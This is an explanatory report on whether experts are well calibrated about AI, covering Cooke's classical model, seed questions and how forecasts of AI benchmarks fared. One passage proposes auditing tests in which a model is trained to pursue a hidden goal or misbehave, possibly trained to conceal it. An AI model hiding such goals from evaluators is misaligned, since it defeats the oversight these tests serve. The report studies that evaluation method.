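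For numerical questions, such as what score the best model will reach on a benchmark, the usual check is the interval hit rate. People give ranges that they are 90 percent sure contain the answer, and the examiner counts how many do. In Moore and Healy's experiment, ranges with about 90 percent confidence contained the true quiz score 73.1 percent of the time. The rate was 55.1 percent before participants had seen the quiz and 85.6 percent after they had taken it, so the shortfall shrank as they learned more but did not disappear. Earlier studies, mostly on subjects that people knew little about, had found rates of 30 to 50 percent. Hit rates are easy to understand, but a forecaster could reach 90 percent by giving nine absurdly wide ranges and one absurdly narrow one, so hit rates should be reported with a measure of the ranges' width.

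### Hard and easy questions

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect, and it is visible in the quiz results above. Moore and Healy explain it with the same arithmetic as regression to the mean, except that here it happens inside a person's head. After a quiz, you have a rough feeling of how it went. You know the feeling is unreliable, so you combine it with what you expected beforehand:

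estimated score = w × expected score + (1 − w) × felt score

The weight w is between 0 and 1, and is larger the less you trust the feeling. Before each quiz, participants expected to score 5.36. After a hard quiz, on which they averaged 0.71, they estimated 1.50, which is 83 percent of the way from their expectation to the truth. After an easy one, their estimates moved 94 percent of the way, presumably because people can tell when they know an easy answer. Because estimates don't move all the way, they are too high after a hard quiz and too low after an easy one. People know even less about how others did, so their estimates of others' scores move less, which is why participants placed themselves too low relative to others on hard quizzes and too high on easy ones. Full feedback after each of the 18 quizzes produced no steady improvement.

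If this is right, a good part of measured overconfidence depends on how the questions are chosen. Moore and Healy note that overconfidence falls when researchers draw questions at random from a subject people know, partly because a random draw includes easy ones. People testing AI experts will be tempted to ask instead about results that surprised the field, because those are more interesting. But a result is surprising because most experts expected something else, so experts would look overconfident on such a test even if they were well calibrated about AI in general.

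## How experts are tested, and what could serve as a test about an AI system

The basic financial quiz is informative because many people fail it. A similar quiz on AI might test whether people know that a language model can state falsehoods, that it can give different answers to the same question, and that a high exam score doesn't prove it can do a job. Nearly every AI developer would get full marks, so the quiz couldn't distinguish good developers from mediocre ones.

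Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, advise against testing experts with almanac questions, such as the population of Venice, because experts answer them no better than other people and the results don't predict how well they judge matters in their own field. Technical questions work better. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment in which teachers at a technical training institution clearly outscored their students on technical items. A test for experts therefore needs questions from their own field whose answers they can't look up, and it must let them say how uncertain they are.

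### Reputation and accuracy

Such questions would be unnecessary if experts' opinions of themselves or each other predicted their accuracy. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, checked whether they do with 123 specialists in medicine, epidemiology, ecology and related fields, at six workshops in Australia and New Zealand. Participants introduced themselves, then privately rated everyone in the room, including themselves, from 0 to 10 on how well they would do on a test of relevant facts. The test had five to ten questions, with answers from regulatory databases, unpublished experiments and similar sources. For each question, participants gave a lowest and highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the range contained the truth. In most workshops, they then discussed their answers and answered again.

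Self-ratings and peer ratings agreed closely, with an overall correlation of 0.85, even in workshops where most people knew their colleagues only from a one-minute introduction. Most participants rated themselves slightly lower than their colleagues rated them. But peer ratings predicted accuracy poorly. Across the workshops, their correlation with the size of people's errors ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 in the first round and from −0.47 to 0.12 in the second. A negative correlation means that highly rated people tended to be more accurate, but none of the correlations was statistically significant.

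This evidence is weaker than it sounds. In the second round, five of the six correlations were negative, and the average was about −0.2. With 13 to 25 people in a workshop, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.4 to 0.55 to be significant, and scores on such a short test depend a lot on luck. Reputation may therefore help predict accuracy, but not by much. Burgman and colleagues compared only the peer ratings with accuracy, but self-ratings tracked peer ratings so closely that self-ratings probably predicted accuracy little better.

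Credentials were also poor predictors of performance in a larger group. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* reports on 76 people who answered questions about the Great Barrier Reef. Their accuracy and calibration didn't clearly differ by title, employer or age, though there was some evidence that people with at least one publication were better calibrated.

The best-known study of this kind is a 2005 book in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock compared experts' political predictions with what happened. He found that regional specialists showed little special skill at predicting events in their own region, according to IFP's *Can policymakers trust forecasters*. Tetlock's team later took part in a five-year forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson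 and Cooke, 2017) recounts that the team picked its superforecasters from more than 3,000 ordinary citizens, based only on their forecasting record.

Experience does improve some experts. Burgman and colleagues give the example of weather forecasters, who find out the next day whether they were right. Political analysts wait years, and can still disagree about what happened. AI developers are somewhere in between. They see a model's output within seconds, but often nobody investigates why the model produced it, and finding out can take months.

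### Cooke's classical model

Since the late 1980s, Roger Cooke of Delft University of Technology and his colleagues have tested experts before relying on them. Their method, the classical model, has informed decisions about nuclear safety, volcanic eruptions and food-borne disease.

The analyst first writes seed questions, usually about ten. Colson and Cooke describe a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes in which nine experts estimated quantities such as the 2006 commercial fish catch before the official figures came out. The analyst's main questions were about 2025 and about a world in which the species had never arrived.

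For every question, seed or otherwise, the expert gives three numbers, her 5, 50 and 95 percent quantiles. Suppose the question is what percentage of a set of requests an AI model will refuse, and a developer answers 20, 30 and 40. She is saying that there is a 5 percent chance that the true figure is below 20, a 45 percent chance that it is between 20 and 30, a 45 percent chance that it is between 30 and 40, and a 5 percent chance that it is above 40. Her three numbers divide the possible answers into four bins. Over ten seed questions, the analyst counts how many true answers fall into each bin. Here are the counts for this developer and for a more cautious colleague:

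| Where the true answer fell | Expected | Developer | Colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% quantile | 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Between 5% and 50% | 4.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Between 50% and 95% | 4.5 | 2 | 5 |
| Above the 95% quantile | 0.5 | 3 | 0 |

Six of the ten answers fell outside ranges that the developer was 90 percent sure of. To turn the counts into a score, the analyst computes

statistic = 2 × sum over the bins of [observed × ln(observed / expected)]

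The developer's statistic is 2 × [3 ln(3/0.5) + 2 ln(2/4.5) + 2 ln(2/4.5) + 3 ln(3/0.5)], or about 15.0. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. The analyst gets it from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of bins. The developer's score is about 0.002, and the colleague, whose statistic is 1.5, scores 0.68.

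An expert could protect her calibration score by giving enormous ranges. If all ten answers fell in the two middle bins, five in each, she would still score 0.55. The information score is there to discourage this. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains all the experts' numbers and the true answer, and extends it by 10 percent on each side. The score is

information = sum over the bins of [p × ln(p / r)]

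where p is the probability the expert gave to a bin and r is the share of the interval that the bin covers. If the interval runs from 0 to 100, the developer's answer of 20, 30 and 40 scores 1.16. Her colleague's answer of 10, 30 and 50, with a range twice as wide, scores 0.58. The analyst averages these scores over the seed questions.

An expert's weight is proportional to her calibration score times her information score. If both people's information scores were typical of their other answers, the developer would get 0.002 × 1.16, or about 0.002, and her colleague would get 0.68 × 0.58, or about 0.39, so the colleague would count nearly 200 times as much. By design, calibration affects the weights far more than information does. Information scores within a panel usually differ by a factor of about three, whereas calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude. The analyst also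 chooses the calibration cut-off that gives the combined panel the best score, and experts below it get no weight. In the Great Lakes study, seven of the nine experts got no weight.

The ranges also serve as a self-rating, as probabilities do in a forecast. But a low calibration score has several possible causes. The developer's errors were split equally above and below her ranges, which suggests overprecision. If six correct answers had all been above her ranges, the cause would have been consistently guessing too low, and the remedy would be different. An expert who knows her subject well may also score badly because she has little practice in putting probabilities on what she knows.

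Most experts score badly on calibration, even when the questions come from their own fields. Across 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, Colson and Cooke found that only 87 of about 320 established specialists had a calibration score above 0.05, a level that 95 percent of perfectly calibrated experts should exceed. About a third scored below 0.0001.

### Whether weighting by performance helps

The early evidence for performance weights was partly circular. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* points out that Cooke and a colleague compared weighting schemes using the classical model's own scoring formula, on the same seed questions used to set the weights. In comparisons of that kind, performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 later studies.

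A fairer comparison tests the weights on seed questions that weren't used to compute them. With ten seed questions, the analyst computes the weights from eight, scores the combined panel on the other two, and repeats this for all 45 ways of choosing eight. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reports this comparison for 49 studies. Performance weights scored better than equal weights in 42 of them because they produced narrower ranges. Their calibration was a little worse, with an average score of 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights, so someone who mainly wants to avoid overconfident advice could prefer equal weights.

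The benefit for single best guesses is also smaller than the headline figure. Cooke and colleagues report that the performance-weighted panel's median was 65 percent closer to the truth than a plain average of the experts' medians. But combining the experts' full distributions with equal weights already improved on that average by 46 percent. By these figures, testing the experts reduced the remaining error by only about 12 percent.

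Other researchers had tested performance weights by removing one seed question at a time, with mixed results. Robert Clemen found that performance weights did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in one analysis and none in a larger one. Colson and Cooke reply that this procedure is biased against performance weights, because removing a question raises the weight of the experts who did badly on it, and the analyst then scores the panel on that question. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020), in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, conclude from their own case that the weights can help, but that nobody can count on this beforehand.

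For judging whether experts understand their field, whether their scores reflect lasting differences between them matters more than how to combine their judgments. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, tested this by shuffling answers among the members of each panel a thousand times. If experts' scores differed only by chance, the real panel's average calibration score should exceed the shuffled panels' 95th percentile in about two of 49 studies. It did so in 20, so some experts are better calibrated than others, at least within one sitting.

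The calibration score assumes that the seed questions are independent, so that a miss on one doesn't make a miss on the next more likely. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, shows that when the true answers share a common cause, a perfectly calibrated expert can fail badly because of one surprise. In his simulations, up to 68 percent of calibrated experts failed under the usual score, when only 5 percent should have. In three real studies, he estimates that 18 to 21 seed questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If the developer's ten questions carried only as much information as five independent ones, her statistic would fall from 15.0 to 7.5 and her calibration score would rise from 0.002 to about 0.06.

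### Seed questions in studies of AI

Recent studies that ask experts about AI risk have mostly chosen them by credentials. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 272 people, required participants to have two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. Qualifications of this kind were weak guides to accuracy in Burgman's workshops.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) comes closer to Cooke's approach. Its experts, who estimate how much language models would help an attacker, get simple calibration exercises and forecasting advice, and superforecasters question their reasoning. The exercises are meant to help people who aren't used to giving probabilities, not to weight experts by their results. A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), measured how well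 each expert agreed with the consensus, but warns that all of them might be far from the true value. One expert gave identical estimates for every benchmark task, regardless of difficulty.

The clearest uses of seed questions in 2026 were on language models. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) used Cooke's weights to combine several models' answers to a multiple-choice exam. The combined answers were 85.9 percent correct with five seed questions per subject and 87.4 percent correct with fifty. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) had panels of language models estimate cybersecurity risks, after first testing the panels on known benchmark scores, a check that would also work on people.

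Such testing may be rare partly because there is little material for it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the report of an expert workshop, notes that experts struggle to make informed judgments without earlier data to calibrate on. Reluctance may matter less than one would expect, since only one of the 124 people at Burgman's workshops refused to let their estimates be used.

### Four possible answer keys

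Hemming and colleagues collect some advice on writing seed questions. They should draw on the knowledge that the main questions require, use the same format, and preferably concern the future. They shouldn't be easy to guess, or so hard that an expert couldn't form a reasonable judgment. For AI systems, at least four sources of answers are available:

| Answer key | Example of a question | When the examiner knows the answer |
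|---|---|---|
| Future benchmark scores | What will the best score on this programming benchmark be in a year? | In a year |
| Outputs on unseen inputs | In how many of ten runs will the model refuse this request? | After running the model |
| Unpublished experiments | How much did removing these documents from the training data change the error rate? | Already |
| A trait trained into a model | What hidden goal did the examiners give this model? | Already |

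**Predicting future benchmark scores** tests whether someone knows how fast the field is moving, but doesn't require much knowledge of how a model works. Lorenz and Fritz hid the score of one AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) and asked their panels to estimate it from a description of the agent and the scores of others. On three cybersecurity benchmarks, the estimates of the two strongest models correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98, with average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. When the researchers also hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, the correlation turned negative on two of the three. Most of the improvement came from revealing the agents' identities, so knowing which models are generally strong seems to be enough for a good result. Real forecasting is harder than this task because next year's best model is usually better than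 all the current ones, and on one benchmark the largest errors came where the hidden agent was better than all those the panel had seen.

Benchmarks also become less useful over time. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right, and that test questions leak into training data. A forecaster could then predict the score correctly but be wrong about the ability it is supposed to measure. Calleo's objection is especially strong here, because one advance in training can raise scores on every benchmark at once. By his formula, if the surprises on any two benchmarks correlate at 0.5 or more, no number of benchmarks counts for more than about seven independent questions.

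**Outputs on unseen inputs** test simulatability, or how well a person can predict what a particular model will do. The examiner can write hundreds of questions and get the model's answers the same afternoon. Because models often respond differently to the same request, the answer should be a frequency over several runs. The examiner also needs a simple baseline. If a model complies with 90 percent of requests, someone who always predicts "comply" gets 90 percent right without showing any insight into the model. A person can also predict skilfully without knowing causes. They can learn from long use that a model refuses questions about poisons without knowing which part of its training is responsible, and may predict badly when the next version behaves differently. A few hundred inputs are also unlikely to reveal a failure that occurs once in a million conversations.

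**Results of unpublished experiments** test knowledge of causes more directly. The examiner describes what the researchers changed, such as the training data or the wording of the instructions, and asks what effect it had. Burgman and colleagues used unpublished results this way in the life sciences. Someone who understands why a model behaves as it does should be able to predict the effect of a change, even one she has never seen before. But the answer key is only as reliable as the experiment, and a result from one small model may not hold for another. The questions will also be unrepresentative if researchers mostly write up results that surprised them. The examiner could avoid this by including every experiment that a laboratory ran in a given month. People who work in that laboratory could not take the test.

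**A trait trained into a model** tests whether evaluators can discover something about the model that nobody has told them. One team trains a model to pursue a hidden goal, or to behave badly in certain circumstances, and another team investigates it. This is close to an evaluator's real job, and the examiners know the answer because they planted the trait, provided they check that the training worked. But a trial is expensive and yields only one answer, so the result depends heavily on luck and on the evaluators' tools and time. A planted trait may also be easier to find than one that arose by accident, or harder if the examiners trained the model to conceal it. The examiners know only what they planted, so if the evaluators find the hidden goal and say they are 95 percent sure that nothing else is wrong with the model, the examiners have no known answer to check that second claim against.

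## Experts' forecasts of AI capabilities compared with what happened

Of the four possible answer keys, future benchmark scores have given researchers by far the most data on people. Since 2021, several groups have asked AI researchers, superforecasters and biologists what AI models would be able to do by a certain date, and many of those dates have passed. Most of the forecasts were too low. That alone doesn't mean the forecasters overrated their knowledge, because they may have said they weren't sure.

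The first clear miss came in a small contest in mid-2021, when the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt had superforecasters predict scores on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems (*The AI Risk Spectrum*, 2025). They expected the best model to solve 12.7 percent of the problems by June 2022, and many considered anything above 20 percent extremely unlikely. The best model solved about 50 percent. Sarma and colleagues note that outcomes in this contest fell in the far tail of the predicted distributions, so the forecasts were overprecise as well as too low.

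They weren't AI experts, but Steinhardt is, and he gave his own probabilities for 2023. The best MATH score that year, 69.6 percent, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, meaning he had given a 59 percent chance to a higher score. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects, the result of 86.4 percent fell at his 66th percentile. A well-calibrated expert would often get results this close to the middle of his ranges, but two results can't establish that Steinhardt was well calibrated.

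*The AI Risk Spectrum* also reports that AI experts underestimated progress more than professional forecasters did. In a much larger tournament held in 2022, professional forecasters underestimated it more than the experts did.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters. The others were domain experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics, mostly from universities, research laboratories and think tanks. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in groups of only experts or only superforecasters, then debated in mixed groups and submitted revised forecasts. They typically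 spent dozens of hours on this. The organisers rewarded accuracy and, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that each group had given to four AI outcomes:

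| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The domain experts gave every outcome more than twice the probability that the superforecasters did, even after the two groups had spent months in discussion. The experts' probabilities were also too low.

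But across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant. A comparison sample of educated members of the public scored far worse, 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

The climate questions help explain why the domain experts did better than the superforecasters on AI but not overall. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median domain expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against predictions of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from domain experts. The domain experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology.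 This made them less wrong about AI, which progressed quickly, but more wrong about hydrogen and carbon capture. Some of their advantage on AI may therefore come from a general optimism about technology rather than from understanding AI models.

Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two very simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't beat trend extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that many of the 38 questions suited the simple methods, because they concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Predicting no change would have done terribly on the AI benchmarks, so its score must have come from other questions. Trend extrapolation is a more serious test, because a specialist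 who did no better than that hasn't shown any special understanding of the models.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Forecasters did much better in a survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress, which asked 421 people around the start of 2025 to predict the state of AI at the end of that year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. AI Digest recruited respondents mainly through its newsletter and social media. Some 73 percent said they had professional or academic experience in AI, most of them five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to be better and cheaper than people at every task by 2030, so the group already believed in fast progress.

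OpenAI announced a strong new model, o3, at about the time the survey opened, and the table gives its scores where they changed the starting point:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine learning research problems (human expert = 1) | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real faults in Python software | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
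| Cybench | Cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer desktop | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. The forecasts were 7 points too high for software repair, nearly 13 points too low for desktop tasks, and 20 points too low for cybersecurity.

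Forecasters' written reasons suggest that the cybersecurity miss was only partly a mistake about AI. Some hadn't looked at the trend and felt that the tasks were hard. Others argued that companies would avoid publishing high scores, because a model that wins hacking competitions attracts scrutiny. The second group misjudged the companies but may have had a good idea of what the models could do.

Some medians were also accurate even though some of the individual forecasts were poor. The estimated maximum scores for the tasks in RE-Bench average 1.82, and some forecasters predicted more than that. Epoch AI suspects they never considered the limit. This is like giving a probability above 100 percent in a financial quiz, but such answers have little effect on a median.

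Respondents' largest error was on revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey page, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true figure at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew almost fivefold. The same respondents overestimated public concern about technology. They predicted that 2 percent of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6 percent did.

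The benchmark forecasts were much better than those in the 2022 tournament, but this can be explained without assuming that the respondents understood AI better than the experts of 2022. They had to look only one year ahead, instead of up to three, and many of them had just seen what o3 could do. They were also enthusiasts, who look like good forecasters whenever progress is fast. Finally, taking the median of 421 answers cancels out a lot of individual error.

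AI Digest has since run a survey for 2026, which nobody can score until the year is over.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now collects monthly forecasts from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) lists 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, technical staff at AI companies, economists and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. For many numerical questions, each person gives a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile. The range between the 25th and 75th should contain the right answer half the time, so LEAP will eventually allow a direct test of overprecision.

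Most LEAP questions concern 2027, 2030 or 2040, but results have already reached or approached several of the median forecasts.

In November and December 2025, the panel predicted scores on the hardest part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming problems. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14 percent of them in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed, five years ahead of the forecast. A reader's comment under that post points out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four leading models had solved one each, and three different problems in total. A score of 33 percent on so small a set is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from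 about 15 to 58 percent. The forecast is also judged by the best result on any set, so one lucky set can decide the outcome. The experts' forecasts were probably still too low, but by less than five years of progress.

The panel's forecasts of time horizons looked too low even sooner. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a software task, timed by how long a human expert would need, a model can complete with 80 percent success. When the survey opened on April 20, 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median predictions for the end of the year as 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

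Anthropic had very probably built that model before the survey opened. If so, the median public forecast for December was a level AI had already reached in April, and the median expert forecast was only slightly higher. The forecasters would then have been partly wrong about what AI could already do, but most of the panel couldn't have known about an unpublished measurement. Anthropic's own staff might have forecast better because they had seen the model, but that wouldn't mean they understood it better.

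On a question about forecasting itself, the superforecasters were the people with knowledge of the subject, and their forecast came closest. The LEAP panel was asked when an AI system would beat a group of superforecasters from 2024 on ForecastBench, a benchmark on which AI systems predict real events. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives the median answers as 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. All three dates therefore look late, although parity falls short of beating the superforecasters and the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation from their 2024 results.

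The panel's forecasts about mathematics are harder to interpret. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts surveyed in August and September 2025 gave a 10 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, a 20 percent chance by 2030 and a 60 percent chance by 2040. Mathematicians had solved only one of these seven famous problems in the 25 years between the prize's announcement and the survey.

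Panellists gave low forecasts for different reasons. Many argued that current AI systems couldn't produce the new concepts that such problems need. Others pointed out that the prize rules require at least two years between publishing a solution and receiving the award, so their low forecasts may be weak evidence of what they thought AI could do.

Exact wording matters for other LEAP questions too. In May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 50 percent chance that the American, British or EU authorities would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains that the suspension didn't count as such a restriction, because Anthropic had already released the models.

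### Biologists' forecasts about AI in their own field

In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute released *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*. In the study, superforecasters and experts in biology and biosecurity predicted when a language model would match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most expected this to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025.

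The experts seem to have made these forecasts shortly before o3's public release, so strictly speaking they misjudged progress over the next few months. But even fast progress can't easily account for an error of five years or more. They probably also underestimated the models available at the time, which would have made their forecasts wrong even if they had judged the speed of progress perfectly.

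These forecasters were experts on biology, so their error is weak evidence of how well AI developers know their models. A virologist knows which laboratory problems are hard for people. To predict a model's score, she also needs to know which problems the model tends to get wrong, and she may never have tried it on her own work.

Epoch AI describes the study as showing that experts drastically underestimated uplift. That overstates the result a little, because the test measures how well a model answers written questions, and a good answer doesn't always help an untrained person at a laboratory bench. Epoch AI found a similar error in the AI Digest survey. The median respondent gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its models' rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high" in 2025, which it did. OpenAI's rules allowed the higher rating if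 a model could either enable an expert to develop a novel threat or give meaningful help to someone with basic training. Many forecasters argued that models wouldn't come up with truly novel threats, and they seem to have been right about that, but they paid too little attention to the second condition.

### Forecasts that came too early

Forecasting panels and tournaments have mostly underestimated AI, but some of the best-known people in the field have overestimated it. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent public predictions, of which five had reached their dates by September 2026. Four of the five had failed: the predictions that radiologists would become obsolete, that AI would write 90 percent of code, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The fifth, that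 an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, came true, although the median superforecaster and the median domain expert had both thought it very unlikely.

The ledger's editors choose "the loudest public predictions", and bold claims are more likely to fail than cautious ones, so one success in five isn't a fair estimate of how accurate these people are. Executives also have commercial reasons to promise a lot. But the list contradicts the general claim that AI experts underestimate AI. Murphy and colleagues found that the heads of leading AI companies expected human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, much sooner than the median expert on the study's panel did. Both groups have a claim to expertise, and their forecasts can't both be right.

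### Were the experts too sure of their forecasts?

Suppose two developers both predict that the best model will score 40 percent on a benchmark, and it scores 70. One was 90 percent sure that the score would be between 15 and 80, and the other was equally sure that it would be between 35 and 45. They underrated AI progress by the same amount, but only the second claimed to know more than she did. Medians leave out these ranges, so the AI Digest medians can't be used to measure overprecision.

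The 2022 tournament provides probabilities, which are more useful. One way to check a forecaster's calibration is to take, for each question, the probability she gave to a result at least as high as the one that occurred. If she is well calibrated, these probabilities should be spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent over many questions, with an average of 50. If the figures in the tournament table are probabilities of this kind, the domain experts' average was 24.6 percent and the superforecasters' was 9.7 percent.

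How surprising this is depends on whether the four outcomes were independent. If they were, the chance that a well-calibrated forecaster would get an average of a or lower, for any a up to 0.25, is

(4a)⁴ / 24

This is 0.985⁴ / 24, or about 4 percent, for the domain experts and 0.389⁴ / 24, or about 0.1 percent, for the superforecasters. On this assumption, the superforecasters were clearly miscalibrated, and the domain experts probably were too.

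But benchmark outcomes tend to move together, which is the problem Calleo raised with seed questions that share a cause. In the extreme case, the four outcomes would be a single event: AI progressing faster than expected between 2022 and 2025. The chance of an average that low would then be 24.6 percent for the domain experts and 9.7 percent for the superforecasters, and neither figure would be strong evidence of miscalibration.

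Forecasts on several benchmarks carry more information than a forecast on one, at least over a single year, but less than they would if the benchmarks were independent. Epoch AI notes that scores on its five benchmarks correlate strongly across models, perhaps because they all reflect one underlying capability. The forecast errors matter more here, and in 2025 they didn't all have the same sign. The same respondents underestimated the cybersecurity score by 20 points and overestimated the software repair score by 7. Over three years, the general pace of progress probably dominates, so the errors would correlate more.

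Misses in different years are also better evidence of a tendency to underestimate progress than several misses in one year. Superforecasters' forecasts for 2022 were too low on the MATH benchmark, and superforecasters in the following year's tournament were too low on it again, even though they could have seen the earlier result. A single piece of bad luck therefore seems a less likely explanation.

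A group's average can also hide overprecise individuals. The domain experts' moderate 21.4 percent for MATH could come from some people who said 60 percent and many who said almost zero. Murphy and colleagues divided the total variation in LEAP experts' forecasts into the uncertainty each expert expressed (49 percent) and disagreement between experts (51 percent).

Those two numbers suggest overprecision even before anyone knows the outcomes. Whatever the right answer to a question turns out to be,

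average squared error of the experts = variance of their estimates + (error of their average estimate)²

For example, if three experts predict scores of 40, 60 and 80 and the result is 60, their average is right, but their typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is 16 points. If the result is 75, their typical error is 22 points. An expert who expects a typical error of 16 points has accounted for the disagreement among the experts, but not for the chance that their average is wrong.

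The average LEAP expert is probably overprecise. If the experts were neither too sure nor too unsure, the variance they express would equal their average squared error. But their disagreement alone is already slightly larger than that variance. Their ranges would therefore be wide enough only if the panel's average were almost exactly right every time, and the results so far suggest that it isn't.

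This argument has weak points. The split summarizes questions with very different units, and LEAP's researchers have to estimate each person's full distribution from three percentiles. Some of the disagreement may also come from people reading a question differently, as the Millennium Prize forecasters did. The argument also can't show how large the overprecision is, which will require counting how often the results fall inside the experts' ranges.

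Forecasts of the distant future can't be scored yet, but revisions to them provide a hint about how well calibrated the forecasters are. A well-calibrated forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of her next revision, because if she could, she would revise her forecast now. Sarma and colleagues report that between two large surveys of AI researchers, one year apart, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. Over the past five years, surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all shifted toward earlier dates. The 264 LEAP experts and superforecasters who rated AI's likely impact in both mid-2025 and spring 2026 also raised their ratings on average. One large revision can be a sensible response to news, but a long run of revisions in the same direction suggests that people have been too attached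 to their earlier views. The researchers' dates also depend on how the question is worded, and describing the same milestone differently can move them by 10 to 15 years.

### Did expertise or confidence predict accuracy?

There is little data on whether forecasters who rated their own expertise highly were more accurate. Most comparisons group forecasters by job or background instead. In the 2022 tournament, domain experts did better than superforecasters on AI benchmarks but not overall. In LEAP, the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers rarely differ by a statistically significant amount. This is surprising if working on AI models gives people special insight into how the models will develop. Either the insight doesn't help with questions of this kind, or all the groups read the same charts and news.

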